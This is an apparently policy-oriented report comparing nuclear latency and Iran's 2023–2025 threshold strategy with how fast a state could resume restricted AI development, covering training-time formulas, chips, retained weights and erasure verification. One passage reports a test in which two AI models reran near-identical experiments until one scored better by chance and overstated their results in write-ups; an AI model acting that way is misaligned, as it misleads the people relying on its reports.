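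A state may stop short of a bomb because it expects to get some of the benefits without one. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country had the research and industry its armed forces needed, and that whether it had to start making atomic bombs depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024) opens with this episode and describes three ways such a state might protect itself.

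Kukoč was practising what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation, a threat to build the bomb if others attack. In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb during the war and then use it. Schell proposed a similar "weaponless deterrence" for a disarmed world, but here other states still have their arsenals. Deterrence by doubt relies on rivals' fear that the state may already have a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that his troops might face one. Iraq had begun a crash programme to have a bomb ready by April, but it lost the war in February.

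As the Iraqi case shows, a bomb that takes time to build may come too late to punish a rival. The rival might conquer the country or destroy its plants first, and a leader who expects to be out of office by the time the bomb is built may not care much about it. Building a bomb is also expensive for the state making the threat, so rivals may not believe it would build one over a minor dispute. And the threat can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants.

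Fuhrmann concludes that latency deters best under three conditions. The state must be able to make bomb material, which shortens the time it needs to build a bomb. It must have much at stake, so that rivals believe it would accept the consequences of arming. And it must show restraint, because a rival that expects it to build the bomb anyway has nothing to gain by holding back. Restraint matters most for deterrence by proliferation, which combines a threat to build with a promise not to build if left alone.

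A state that wants to deter other governments by threatening to build a bomb needs a breakout time too short for them to stop it. Such a short breakout time alarms its rivals and makes any agreement difficult, because other governments want enough time to respond.

Statistical studies disagree about the effects of nuclear latency. Fuhrmann and Tkach, in *Almost Nuclear* (2015), assembled a dataset of latent states and found some evidence that latency lowered a state's chance of becoming the target of a military dispute. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), compared measures of latency with a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They predicted that the capacity Iran kept under the 2015 deal was more likely to harm its security and economy than help them.

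Such comparisons are difficult because states with dangerous rivals are more likely to build the plants, and would get into more disputes than other states even if the plants had no effect. Fuhrmann accepts that the earlier studies, including his own, may not have isolated cause and effect. In *Reaping Rewards*, a later chapter of the same book, he examines what changes when a state first becomes latent, using a statistical design meant to separate the effect of latency from the effect of being in danger. He tests outcomes including fatal military disputes, international crises and how closely other states' foreign policies match the latent state's.

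He also objects that the earlier studies did not separate the conditions under which latency should help from those under which it should not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state without the plants has a 5% chance each year of getting into a serious dispute. Latency lowers the chance to 4% for states that show restraint and raises it to 7% for states racing to build a bomb. If two-thirds of latent states are restrained, the average for latent states is still 5%, and a study that pooled them would find no effect.

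NSI's *Influence Without Arms*, a summary of a talk Fuhrmann gave in 2025, reports results that fit this pattern. In his data, which run from 1939 to 2012, adversaries tended to adopt more favourable policies towards latent states with restrained programmes, while states actively pursuing weapons often faced entrenched opposition and the risk of preventive strikes. The distinction is plausible, but it requires judging what each government intended, which is easier for historians than it was for rivals at the time. Fuhrmann expects the benefits to be small and unreliable.

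The political scientist Tristan Volpe doubts that a state very close to a bomb can convincingly show restraint. In *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) and a 2023 book, he studied states that used the threat of a bomb to extract concessions, often from Washington. The threat isn't believable if a state has too little capacity, but a state with too much can't convincingly promise to hold back in return for concessions, because others assume that it will build the bomb anyway. The strategy works best at about the point where a state becomes able to make bomb material.

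Fuhrmann replies that even an advanced state can reassure others by keeping to the NPT and by avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. Volpe wrote mainly about extracting concessions, which is harder than deterring an attack, so both could be right. They differ most about a state that has gone well past the middle of Volpe's range without deciding to build a bomb, as Iran had from 2023 to 2025.

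### Iran's threats, 2023 to 2025

In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer (2026) reconstructs how Iran tried to use its nuclear latency after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Brewer, a former American counterproliferation official, relied on public statements, press reports, intelligence assessments and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He had no access to Iran's internal deliberations, so he inferred what its leaders believed from what they said and did.

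For about six months, Iran's leaders seem to have regarded the nuclear programme as an asset. Iran sped up its production of uranium enriched to 60% in November 2023, just after the IAEA's board had met without censuring it. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. A former head of the organisation compared the programme to a car whose engine and gearbox Iran had made separately.

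The United States did hold back at first. It opposed censuring Iran at the board in November and March, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding the programme. It was also slow to retaliate when groups allied with Iran attacked American forces. But Washington was trying to prevent a regional war in any case, which made it easy to pressure in this way. After an attack killed three American soldiers in January 2024, the United States bombed 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

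Iran's threats became explicit in April. Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria on 1 April, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel on 13 April. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, the Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for protecting its nuclear sites warned that Iran might rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked or even threatened them. Israel's reply on 19 April hit only air defences near a nuclear site, and Iranian officials may have concluded that the threat had worked. In May an adviser to the supreme leader said that a threat to Iran's existence would leave it "no choice". Brewer says this was the first conflict in which Iranian officials had threatened to build nuclear weapons if an enemy crossed certain lines.

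Over the rest of the year, Iran lost most of its other means of deterring Israel. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. On 26 October, Israel struck Iran, destroying its best air defences and much of its equipment for making missile fuel. In December, the Syrian government, another Iranian ally, fell.

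In October 2024, Iranian officials said very little about building a bomb, although they had more reason than in April to fear an attack on the country's nuclear sites. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation stressed that leaving the NPT would require a vote in parliament and a 90-day wait. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders by then saw the programme as a vulnerability and thought that threats would invite an attack.

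In private, Iran moved closer to a bomb. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that would be useful for a weapon. By July, US agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Late that year or early in 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring faster ways to make a crude bomb. Brewer considers this work a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

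The case is a hard test for Fuhrmann because Iran arguably met all of his conditions. It could make bomb material within weeks, and by 2025 its government's survival may have been at stake. American and Israeli intelligence also agreed that the supreme leader had not authorised a bomb, so the programme was not clearly a weapons programme. Deterrence by proliferation should have had a good chance of working, but it failed to protect the nuclear sites themselves.

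Fuhrmann could fairly answer that he promised only better odds of success, but then no single failure could refute him. His condition of restraint is a more serious problem. Once Iran was a few months from a weapon and secretly closing the remaining gaps, the absence of a final order to build one did not reassure Israel. Volpe's account fits the case better on this point.

The attack also went against Fuhrmann's argument that enrichment plants discourage preventive strikes. He had reasoned that such programmes are usually spread over many sites and that attackers fear releasing radioactive material. The United States still bombed Iran's plant at Fordow, which he had mentioned and which lies deep under a mountain. But the stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, which supports his narrower point that an advanced programme is hard to eliminate.

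Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. That is accurate for these years, but other causes contributed. Israel had become more willing to take risks after October 2023, and it had excellent intelligence about Iran. By early 2025 it had also crossed most of the red lines set by Iranian officials, and Iran had not rushed to build a bomb in response. Israel considered striking the nuclear sites in October 2024, and Brewer attributes its restraint mainly to American opposition. The next US administration allowed the attack. Israel might have left the same centrifuges alone for longer if Hezbollah had still been strong or the United States had still objected.

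*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026), published after the strikes, keeps Fuhrmann's three conditions and names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the states best placed to meet them. Few foreign observers think any of these states is working on a bomb.

### Why rivals bombed Iran and left Japan alone

The bargaining example from earlier in the report helps explain the difference. State A preferred to fight at once because fighting brought it 170, while waiting for B to break out would leave it with 130 at most. That assumed A's losses from fighting would be only 10. If they were 60, fighting would bring A 120, and A would do better to wait, even though B could break out just as fast.

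An attack on Japan's plants would probably mean war with the United States. The likely attackers, China and North Korea, already have nuclear weapons, so a Japanese bomb would weaken their position less than an Iranian bomb would weaken Israel's. Israel has long been the only nuclear power in its region. When it attacked Iran in 2025, Iran was weakened, the United States had consented, and Israel believed it had a great deal to lose by waiting.

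Iran's history suggests that breakout time and openness matter too. From 2016 to 2018 it was a latent state with a breakout time of about a year, inspectors had wide access, and nobody bombed its plants. By June 2025 its breakout time was under two weeks, inspectors had lost track of its centrifuge production, and foreign intelligence had found work on weapon design. Hezbollah was also much stronger in the earlier period, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to the nuclear deal. But it does show that a hostile state can keep an enrichment industry under an agreement without being attacked immediately.

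A verified agreement that lets a state keep the ability to build a bomb is safest when the state would need a long time to build one, has little reason to want one, and is not secretly working on one, and when its rivals would suffer heavily for attacking first. Inspectors can measure some of these conditions, but they cannot verify whether an ally is willing to fight to defend the state, which may matter most for a country like Japan.

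Those political conditions can change even when a country's nuclear facilities do not. In *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House reports that debates about nuclear weapons in Japan and South Korea have become serious, driven by the Chinese and North Korean arsenals and by doubts about American protection. It fears that governments will conclude from the war that Iran would have been safe if it had already had a bomb. They might also notice that Iran was attacked while it was still working towards one. A government that accepts both lessons would want to keep its latent capability low and unthreatening for as long as it trusts its protector, and to build a bomb very quickly if it loses that trust.

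## How quickly could a state resume restricted AI development?

Nearly all estimates of Iran's breakout time measured how long it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent to that threshold, so breakout time, counted from a state's decision to resume restricted development, could be weeks or years depending on which forbidden result is chosen as the endpoint.

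### Where should the count end?

The simplest end point is a finished model whose training took more than a permitted number of operations (single additions or multiplications). But this total is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, took nearly 10^27 operations to train, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Its competitor Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10^26, about a tenth as many, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Someone replied there that Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more. But Anthropic said the models trained with no more than 10^26 operations included some that had advanced the frontier, and a limit of 10^26 would have allowed them.

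Any fixed compute limit also becomes outdated as training compute grows. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

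Negotiators could instead limit how high AI models may score on tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A state that wanted a model 14 points above the limit would need about a year at that pace. But inspectors can't test a model until it exists, and by then the state may have copied it.

Another candidate is full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems could design and train their successors without human help. Rivals may fear this more than any single model, because progress could then become very fast. It would be hard to recognise from outside. Although METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it only "plausible" that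 the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

A decisive military lead is closest to what governments worry about, but nobody knows how to calculate how long a state would take to gain one. The state would have to build the AI model into its weapons, intelligence work or cyber operations, and whether that produced a decisive lead would depend on its rivals' defences. Analysts measured Iran's breakout time to the point where it had enough material for a bomb, partly because inspectors can watch large enrichment plants. The same reasoning favours measuring AI breakout time to the point where a model is finished, since the largest training runs also need large facilities.

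With that end point, the breakout time has four parts:

B = T_chips + T_staff + T_training + T_deployment

T_chips is the time to regain chips and electricity. T_staff is the time to reassemble the engineers and get the software working. T_training is the length of the training run, and T_deployment is the time to test the model and put it to use. Some of these can overlap, since engineers can prepare the software while builders finish a data center. If the state already has a model it wants to use, the first three times may be zero.

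### How long does a training run take?

Training time is a matter of simple division:

T_training = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from one another and recovering from faults. Take a run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, with 40% utilisation:

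10^27 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

With a million chips, the same run takes 29 days. A chip rated at 10^15 is roughly an Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI uses as its unit for comparing chips. The largest data center it knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the leading developers used at the end of 2025. The table applies the formula to these figures and adds a run five times larger to represent another year of growth.

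| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Run of 10^27 | Run of 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100,000 | 289 days | 4 years |
| All of SpaceXAI's compute, end of 2025 | 615,000 | 47 days | 235 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 | 19 days | 96 days |
| All of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 17 days | 83 days |
| Meta's Hyperion site, expected by January 2028 | 3,700,000 | 8 days | 39 days |

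These times are rough estimates. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total between 1.25 and 2.19 million, so the smaller run would take between 13 and 23 days. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If it kept serving them, the run would take 33 days. A company's total also covers many sites, and the links between them may be too slow to train one model efficiently across them.

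Developing a model also requires experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and other developers show a similar pattern. A state that had finished its experiments before the pause could go straight to the final run. If it still needed experiments that used three times as much compute as the run itself, the total time at Colossus 2 would rise from 19 days to 77.

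At the other extreme, a state with few chips gains little by running them for longer. Epoch AI calculates that commercial runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waited for better chips and methods could finish the same work sooner. So 289 days is near the practical maximum. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, quotes an Epoch analyst who thought a run of 10^27 would need at least 200,000 chips. That many would take 145 days by the formula.

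### Chips, buildings and staff

If a pause lets data centers continue commercial work, T_chips stays close to zero, because a government could order the operators to switch to training. It could also use machines beyond those used by the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Countries differ greatly in how much AI compute they could use. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch analysis, counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025, so China's share would be very roughly two million. If China could combine only a tenth of those for one training run, 10^27 operations would take about five months.

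T_chips becomes much longer if an agreement removes the chips or the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to buy chips in large numbers, one to two years to build a data center, and two to three years to build a very large one with its own power plant. Its more recent figure for a gigawatt site, the scale of today's largest, is 2.1 years. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the average wait for a power connection in the United States is four years.

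Those are mostly commercial timetables, and a government in a hurry could divert electricity from other users. xAI, the company behind Colossus, says it got the original site running in 122 days after being told to expect 24 months. It used an empty factory in Memphis, according to an investor report by BOND. That site was far smaller than Colossus 2, but it shows that the usual construction times are not a safe minimum. New construction at least gives some warning. Epoch AI tracks American sites through satellite images and permits, and usually assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation. Satellite images would show much less of a conversion inside an existing factory.

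Nobody has measured how long a state would need to reassemble a research team after a pause. It might take only a few weeks if the engineers had been working on permitted models with the same software, but many months if they had scattered to other industries. AI can already do some of the engineers' work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague prompt, carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model by itself.

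### Better methods found during the pause

AI developers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Epoch AI estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of about three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. In Iran's case, research alone could not reduce the enrichment work needed to produce a bomb's worth of uranium.

Suppose researchers kept up this pace through a pause and the state then broke out with 100,000 chips. A model equivalent to one that originally needed 10^27 operations would take:

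| Length of pause | Methods improve 2× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 289 days | 289 days |
| One year | 145 days | 96 days | 48 days |
| Two years | 72 days | 32 days | 8 days |

After about 25 months at the middle rate, training the model would take fewer than 10^26 operations. If the agreement's limit were 10^26, the state could then train the model without exceeding it.

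Inspectors would struggle to detect research into better methods, because a method may be a few pages of mathematics and code, and small experiments look much like permitted work. backslashN points out that this is a problem for Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish their methods on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10^26 operations are enough for a dangerous model, 10,000 chips could train it in 289 days. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 100,000 chips, although they may have gone to many different buyers.

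The table probably overstates how much progress researchers could make during a pause. They achieved the threefold rate while their compute was growing quickly and they could test ideas in very large runs. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and a state that had not been able to test its methods at scale would risk having them fail in its one big run.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

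Existing AI models could, however, speed up a restart if a pause allowed researchers to keep using them. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

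Doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the speed of research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. By Epoch's figures, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for a combined fifteenfold gain. Twice the pace means two such gains in a year, or 225-fold. If compute still grows only fivefold, efficiency must grow 45-fold instead of threefold, which is like fitting three and a half years of research on methods into one. Cotra's own assumptions give a speed-up of two to three times.

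Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

speed of research on methods = √(labour × compute for experiments)

A company needs the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour to do research two to three times as fast with the same compute for experiments. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve.

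*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI that points to much weaker abilities. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and worked alone to find an idea, program it, test it and improve it.

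Adjusted for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that seemed to remember the published paper still could not fully match it, so they struggled both to find ideas and to carry them out.

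The two results are compatible because METR measured a company in which skilled people used AI, while Epoch tested AI working alone. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. METR's evidence is the better guide for a state that has kept its researchers. Epoch's evidence matters more if the forbidden result is full automation, but Epoch tested only one invention. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the companies' unreleased models are stronger than their public ones.

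METR's number should be treated with caution too. Different ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The scores also come from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation for the speed-up. It is reasonable to conclude that AI was making research at Anthropic noticeably faster by late 2026, but the estimate is too uncertain to plan around a precise factor of two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the next year.

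A pause could create such a bottleneck by restricting experiments. Suppose AI multiplies researchers' labour by ten, but the agreement cuts their compute for experiments to a hundredth. In Cotra's model, research speed becomes √(10 × 0.01), or about a third of normal. A year of secret research would then shorten the 289-day run to only about 204 days. If the agreement did not restrict experiments, a year of research at two to three times the normal speed would shorten the run to between 11 and 32 days. The model is too simple to trust at such extremes, but it suggests that an agreement limiting only large training runs would lack an important restriction on compute for experiments.

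### How do the inputs compare with uranium?

Inspectors could count some inputs to AI much as they counted Iran's centrifuges, but others have no counterpart in the calculation for uranium.

| Input | Physical? | Can inspectors count it? | Slow to replace? | Useful for civilian work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes | Yes, at declared sites | Months, with working centrifuges | Yes, mostly at low enrichment |
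| Centrifuges | Yes | Yes, at declared sites | Iran installed 5,000 to 6,000 a year | Yes, for reactor fuel |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes, at declared sites | About half a year to buy, if sellers will supply them | Yes, very widely |
| Data centers and power | Yes | Yes, and satellites can see large ones | One to three years | Yes, very widely |
| Training methods | No | No | Nobody can take them away | Yes |
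| Researchers' skill | No | Only as a head count | Years to train new people | Yes |

Chips are the closest match to centrifuges, and in one respect they are easier to control, because few countries can make advanced chips, whereas Iran makes its own centrifuges. But outsiders do not know where most chips are. Epoch's survey of large data centers covered only 26% of the world's AI capacity in March 2026, although it probably included most of the largest sites. Inspectors with a right of entry would locate chips better than satellites, provided that owners declared everything.

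AI chips differ from centrifuges most in their civilian use. Iran could give up two-thirds of its centrifuges with little effect on daily life because it could buy reactor fuel abroad, but a country that gave up two-thirds of its AI chips would lose services that businesses and households use every day. Governments will therefore want a pause to leave most chips running. That would be like letting Iran keep all its centrifuges on condition that it used them only for reactor fuel.

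### Breakout times under different agreements

The table below estimates how long a state would need to produce a model equivalent to one that took 10^27 operations to train at the start of the pause. The estimates include two to six weeks to prepare the staff and software, and two to four weeks to test the model and put it to use. Both ranges are guesses, while the training times come from the formula. "Hidden progress" means one year of improvement in methods at Epoch's middle rate.

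| What the state has when it breaks out | Time to regain chips | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million chips at one working site, with hidden progress | None | 6 days | 1 to 2.5 months |
| The same site, without hidden progress | None | 19 days | 1.5 to 3 months |
| 100,000 chips, with hidden progress | None | 96 days | 4 to 5.5 months |
| 100,000 chips, without hidden progress | None | 289 days | 10 to 12 months |
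| Staff and software, but no large site | 2 to 3 years | 19 days | A little over 2 to 3 years |

In the last row, engineers prepare while the builders work. A rushed conversion like the first Colossus could cut that time considerably, but it would probably house fewer chips.

At a site as large as Colossus 2, the training run is no longer the main delay. Hidden progress saves only 13 days there, compared with 193 days for a state with 100,000 chips. The guesses about staff and testing matter more at such a site than the training run or hidden progress. Governments with the five-month delay in the report's first example would be too late in the first two cases and in time in the last two. The third case could go either way.

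None of these times applies to full automation of AI research. Cotra says that, by naive extrapolation from METR's findings, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. That assumes a company working at full speed, which a state coming out of a pause would first have to regain. If the failures in Epoch's test reflect a lasting weakness, automation could take many years, no matter how many chips the state had kept.

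## Do retained model weights make breakout immediate?

If a state has kept the weights of the model it wants, along with its chips and staff, its breakout time is just T_deployment, the time to test the model and put it to use. This time could be very short, but it depends on which model the state has kept, how many chips it has and what the agreement forbids.

### A stockpile that anyone can copy

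A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, fills about one terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. That fits on a single ordinary drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the file copies in about 13 minutes:

(10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

Someone who sends a copy of a model's weights still has the original. If Iran moved its 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% from one tunnel to another, the first tunnel would be empty. If it divided the uranium equally among ten states, each would get a tenth, whereas ten states that shared a model's weights would each get the whole model. Inspectors can also detect missing uranium by comparing a stock with the records of the plant that made it, but secretly copying a file leaves no shortfall for them to find.

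Still, both stockpiles preserve earlier work. Uranium enriched to 60% has had about 97% of the enrichment work a bomb needs, and finished weights have had all of their training. Iran would need centrifuges to finish the enrichment, and the holder of the weights needs chips to run them.

A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13, and 16 would leave some room for working data. Sixteen H100s in a data center use roughly as much electricity as a dozen American homes. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly halve the number of chips, with some loss of accuracy.

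The table shows what the holder of such a model could do with different numbers of chips. The training times come from the previous section's formula. Training takes several times as much memory as running the model, so it isn't possible on 16 chips.

| H100s available | Copies running at once | Further training with 10^24 operations | A new model with 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | Not practical | Not practical |
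| 10,000 | 625 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,500,000 | About 94,000 | Half an hour | 19 days |

Each copy can serve many users. If every group of 16 chips at the largest site passed the file on to another group after receiving it, the number of copies would double every 13 minutes, and all 94,000 groups would have it in less than four hours.

### Four kinds of retained model

*AI breakout time*, a 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, includes the option of freezing development at today's frontier. If an agreement did this and let existing models stay in service, the holder of a permitted model would already have it running. On the first day of a breakout, the holder could take chips away from customers and use the model for cyberattacks, weapons or AI research. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for monitoring data centers, treats the use of an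 approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to defend against. The holder could also use the model for distillation, in which one model produces many examples and another, usually smaller, model learns from them. But running more copies of a permitted model would not raise its capabilities above the frozen level. To exceed that level, the holder would have to train the model further or build a successor.

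An agreement might instead forbid some existing models but let their owners store the weights. With chips at hand, an owner could regain the full forbidden capability within hours. The owner could then run the model at scale, distil it into smaller models that need fewer chips, and use it to speed up research on a successor. Restoring the model would not, by itself, give the owner any capability beyond what it had when it shelved the model. The previous section allowed two to four weeks for testing a new model, but a few days might be enough here because the staff would already know the model.

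A state or company might also have a model that it never declared. This is a realistic worry because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, companies' unreleased models are stronger than their public ones. The holder of such a model would start above the level at which its rivals believed everyone had stopped. It would break the agreement by leaving the model off a list, so inspectors would have no sudden change of activity to detect. However, running the model on monitored chips would risk exposure, so to keep it secret, the holder could run it only on chips it had also hidden.

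Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so no agreement to delete weights can reduce the world's AI capabilities below those of the strongest open-weight model. If that model is six months behind the frontier, deleting every other model would undo only about seven points of progress on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which has been rising by about 14 points a year. Holding an open-weight model doesn't by itself give anyone a lead, because rivals can download it too. Any lead comes from having more chips or from training the model further.

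AI agents are getting better at that further training. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports on PostTrainBench, which tests how much an agent can improve an open-weight model. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% less than a year later. With extra compute, the leading agent's versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model collectively beat the official release, which human developers had tuned. Because that model is small, the result does not show how much the largest models could improve. But it suggests that the capability available from existing open weights could keep rising during a pause, even if nobody published a new model.

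Breakout is immediate when a state restarts a shelved model on chips it already has. It would take longer if the forbidden result is a model better than any the state has kept, because the state would still have to train it. Calling breakout immediate also exaggerates what a state with the weights but only a few dozen chips could do. Even a state with the weights and enough chips would need more time to turn the model into a military advantage.

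### Can anyone prove that a model is gone?

Inspectors can confirm that a particular device has erased its contents. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method for small devices such as sensors. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit has no room for anything else. The proof holds as long as the inspector knows the size of the memory, nobody has altered the hardware and the device gets no outside help.

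Outside help is a serious problem in a data center, where machines are connected. A device could send the random data to another machine, keep its old contents, and fetch the data back when the inspector asked for it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes methods of this kind as "trivially defeated" when a device has such help, and proposes timing the answers. The inspector asks for randomly chosen blocks and rejects any reply slow enough to have come from another machine.

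Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early experiments with this approach on AI hardware. Sending random data to a whole rack would take two to three hours, so the engineers had the machine generate the filler itself from a short seed, with each value depending on earlier ones. A cheater might leave some values out, store a forbidden file in their place and recompute the missing values on demand. The engineers assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the processor they tested could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation. They therefore arranged the values so that recovering a missing one would take at least 65,536 steps.

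Wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take an estimated 43 minutes. Wiping its disks could take more than a day, because drives slow down sharply during long writes. The operator also has to wipe every device at the same time, or it could move a file from one to another. Amodo Design expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped on each tray, mostly for the operating system and drivers. That is far too small for a terabyte of weights, although the unwiped space on a thousand trays would add up to about that much. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, nobody seems to have shown yet that timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

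Perito and Tsudik wanted to erase a device so they could load approved software and be sure nothing else was on it. Inspectors could do the same with a data center by having the operator wipe it, load only permitted models and let them monitor whatever entered afterwards. They would then know what that site held, but not whether a copy of the weights was stored on a drive somewhere else.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from an Oxford research group, notes that a state can easily demonstrate a capability it has but would struggle to show that it lacks one. According to the report, the finite supply of computing power helps somewhat, because the more of it a state can account for, the less it could have used for anything hidden. A gap in the state's records of past chip use big enough for a large training run might expose an undeclared model, but the records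 would not reveal an extra copy of a known model, because copying a file takes almost no computing power.

An order to delete a model would still restrict the states that disobeyed it. Once a government had announced that a model was gone, it could use a hidden copy only in secret, with staff who knew they were breaking the agreement. One person can keep a copy on a drive, but running thousands of copies takes a data center and its staff, any of whom might report it. The order would also have to cover smaller models distilled from the deleted one.

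The time added by deleting weights depends on how many chips the state keeps. By the previous section's figures, retraining a deleted 10^27-operation model would take 19 days with 1.5 million H100s and 289 days with 100,000. A proposal to reach a target breakout time by destroying frontier weights therefore also needs a limit on chips.

### Keys and custodians

The owner of the weights could encrypt them instead of deleting them, and give several parties a share of the key. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper about training models on private data, uses an arrangement in which any t of N parties can decrypt together, while a smaller group learns nothing. With five parties and a threshold of three, a state holding one share would need two accomplices to unlock the weights illegally. Legitimate use would be blocked if three parties refused or lost their shares, or if just one did when all five shares were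 required. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably require both shares, so each government could veto the other's use of the model, including civilian use.

The main weakness is that the owner had the weights before anyone encrypted them and may have kept an unencrypted copy. Sharing the key fully solves the problem only if no single party has ever had the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes building such a model by having participants train and run it jointly, each handling only a part. The parts keep changing so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The design assumes that the project needs far more compute than any participant or group of attackers can provide. A large state might well have that much compute, and the method can't be applied to models that already exist.

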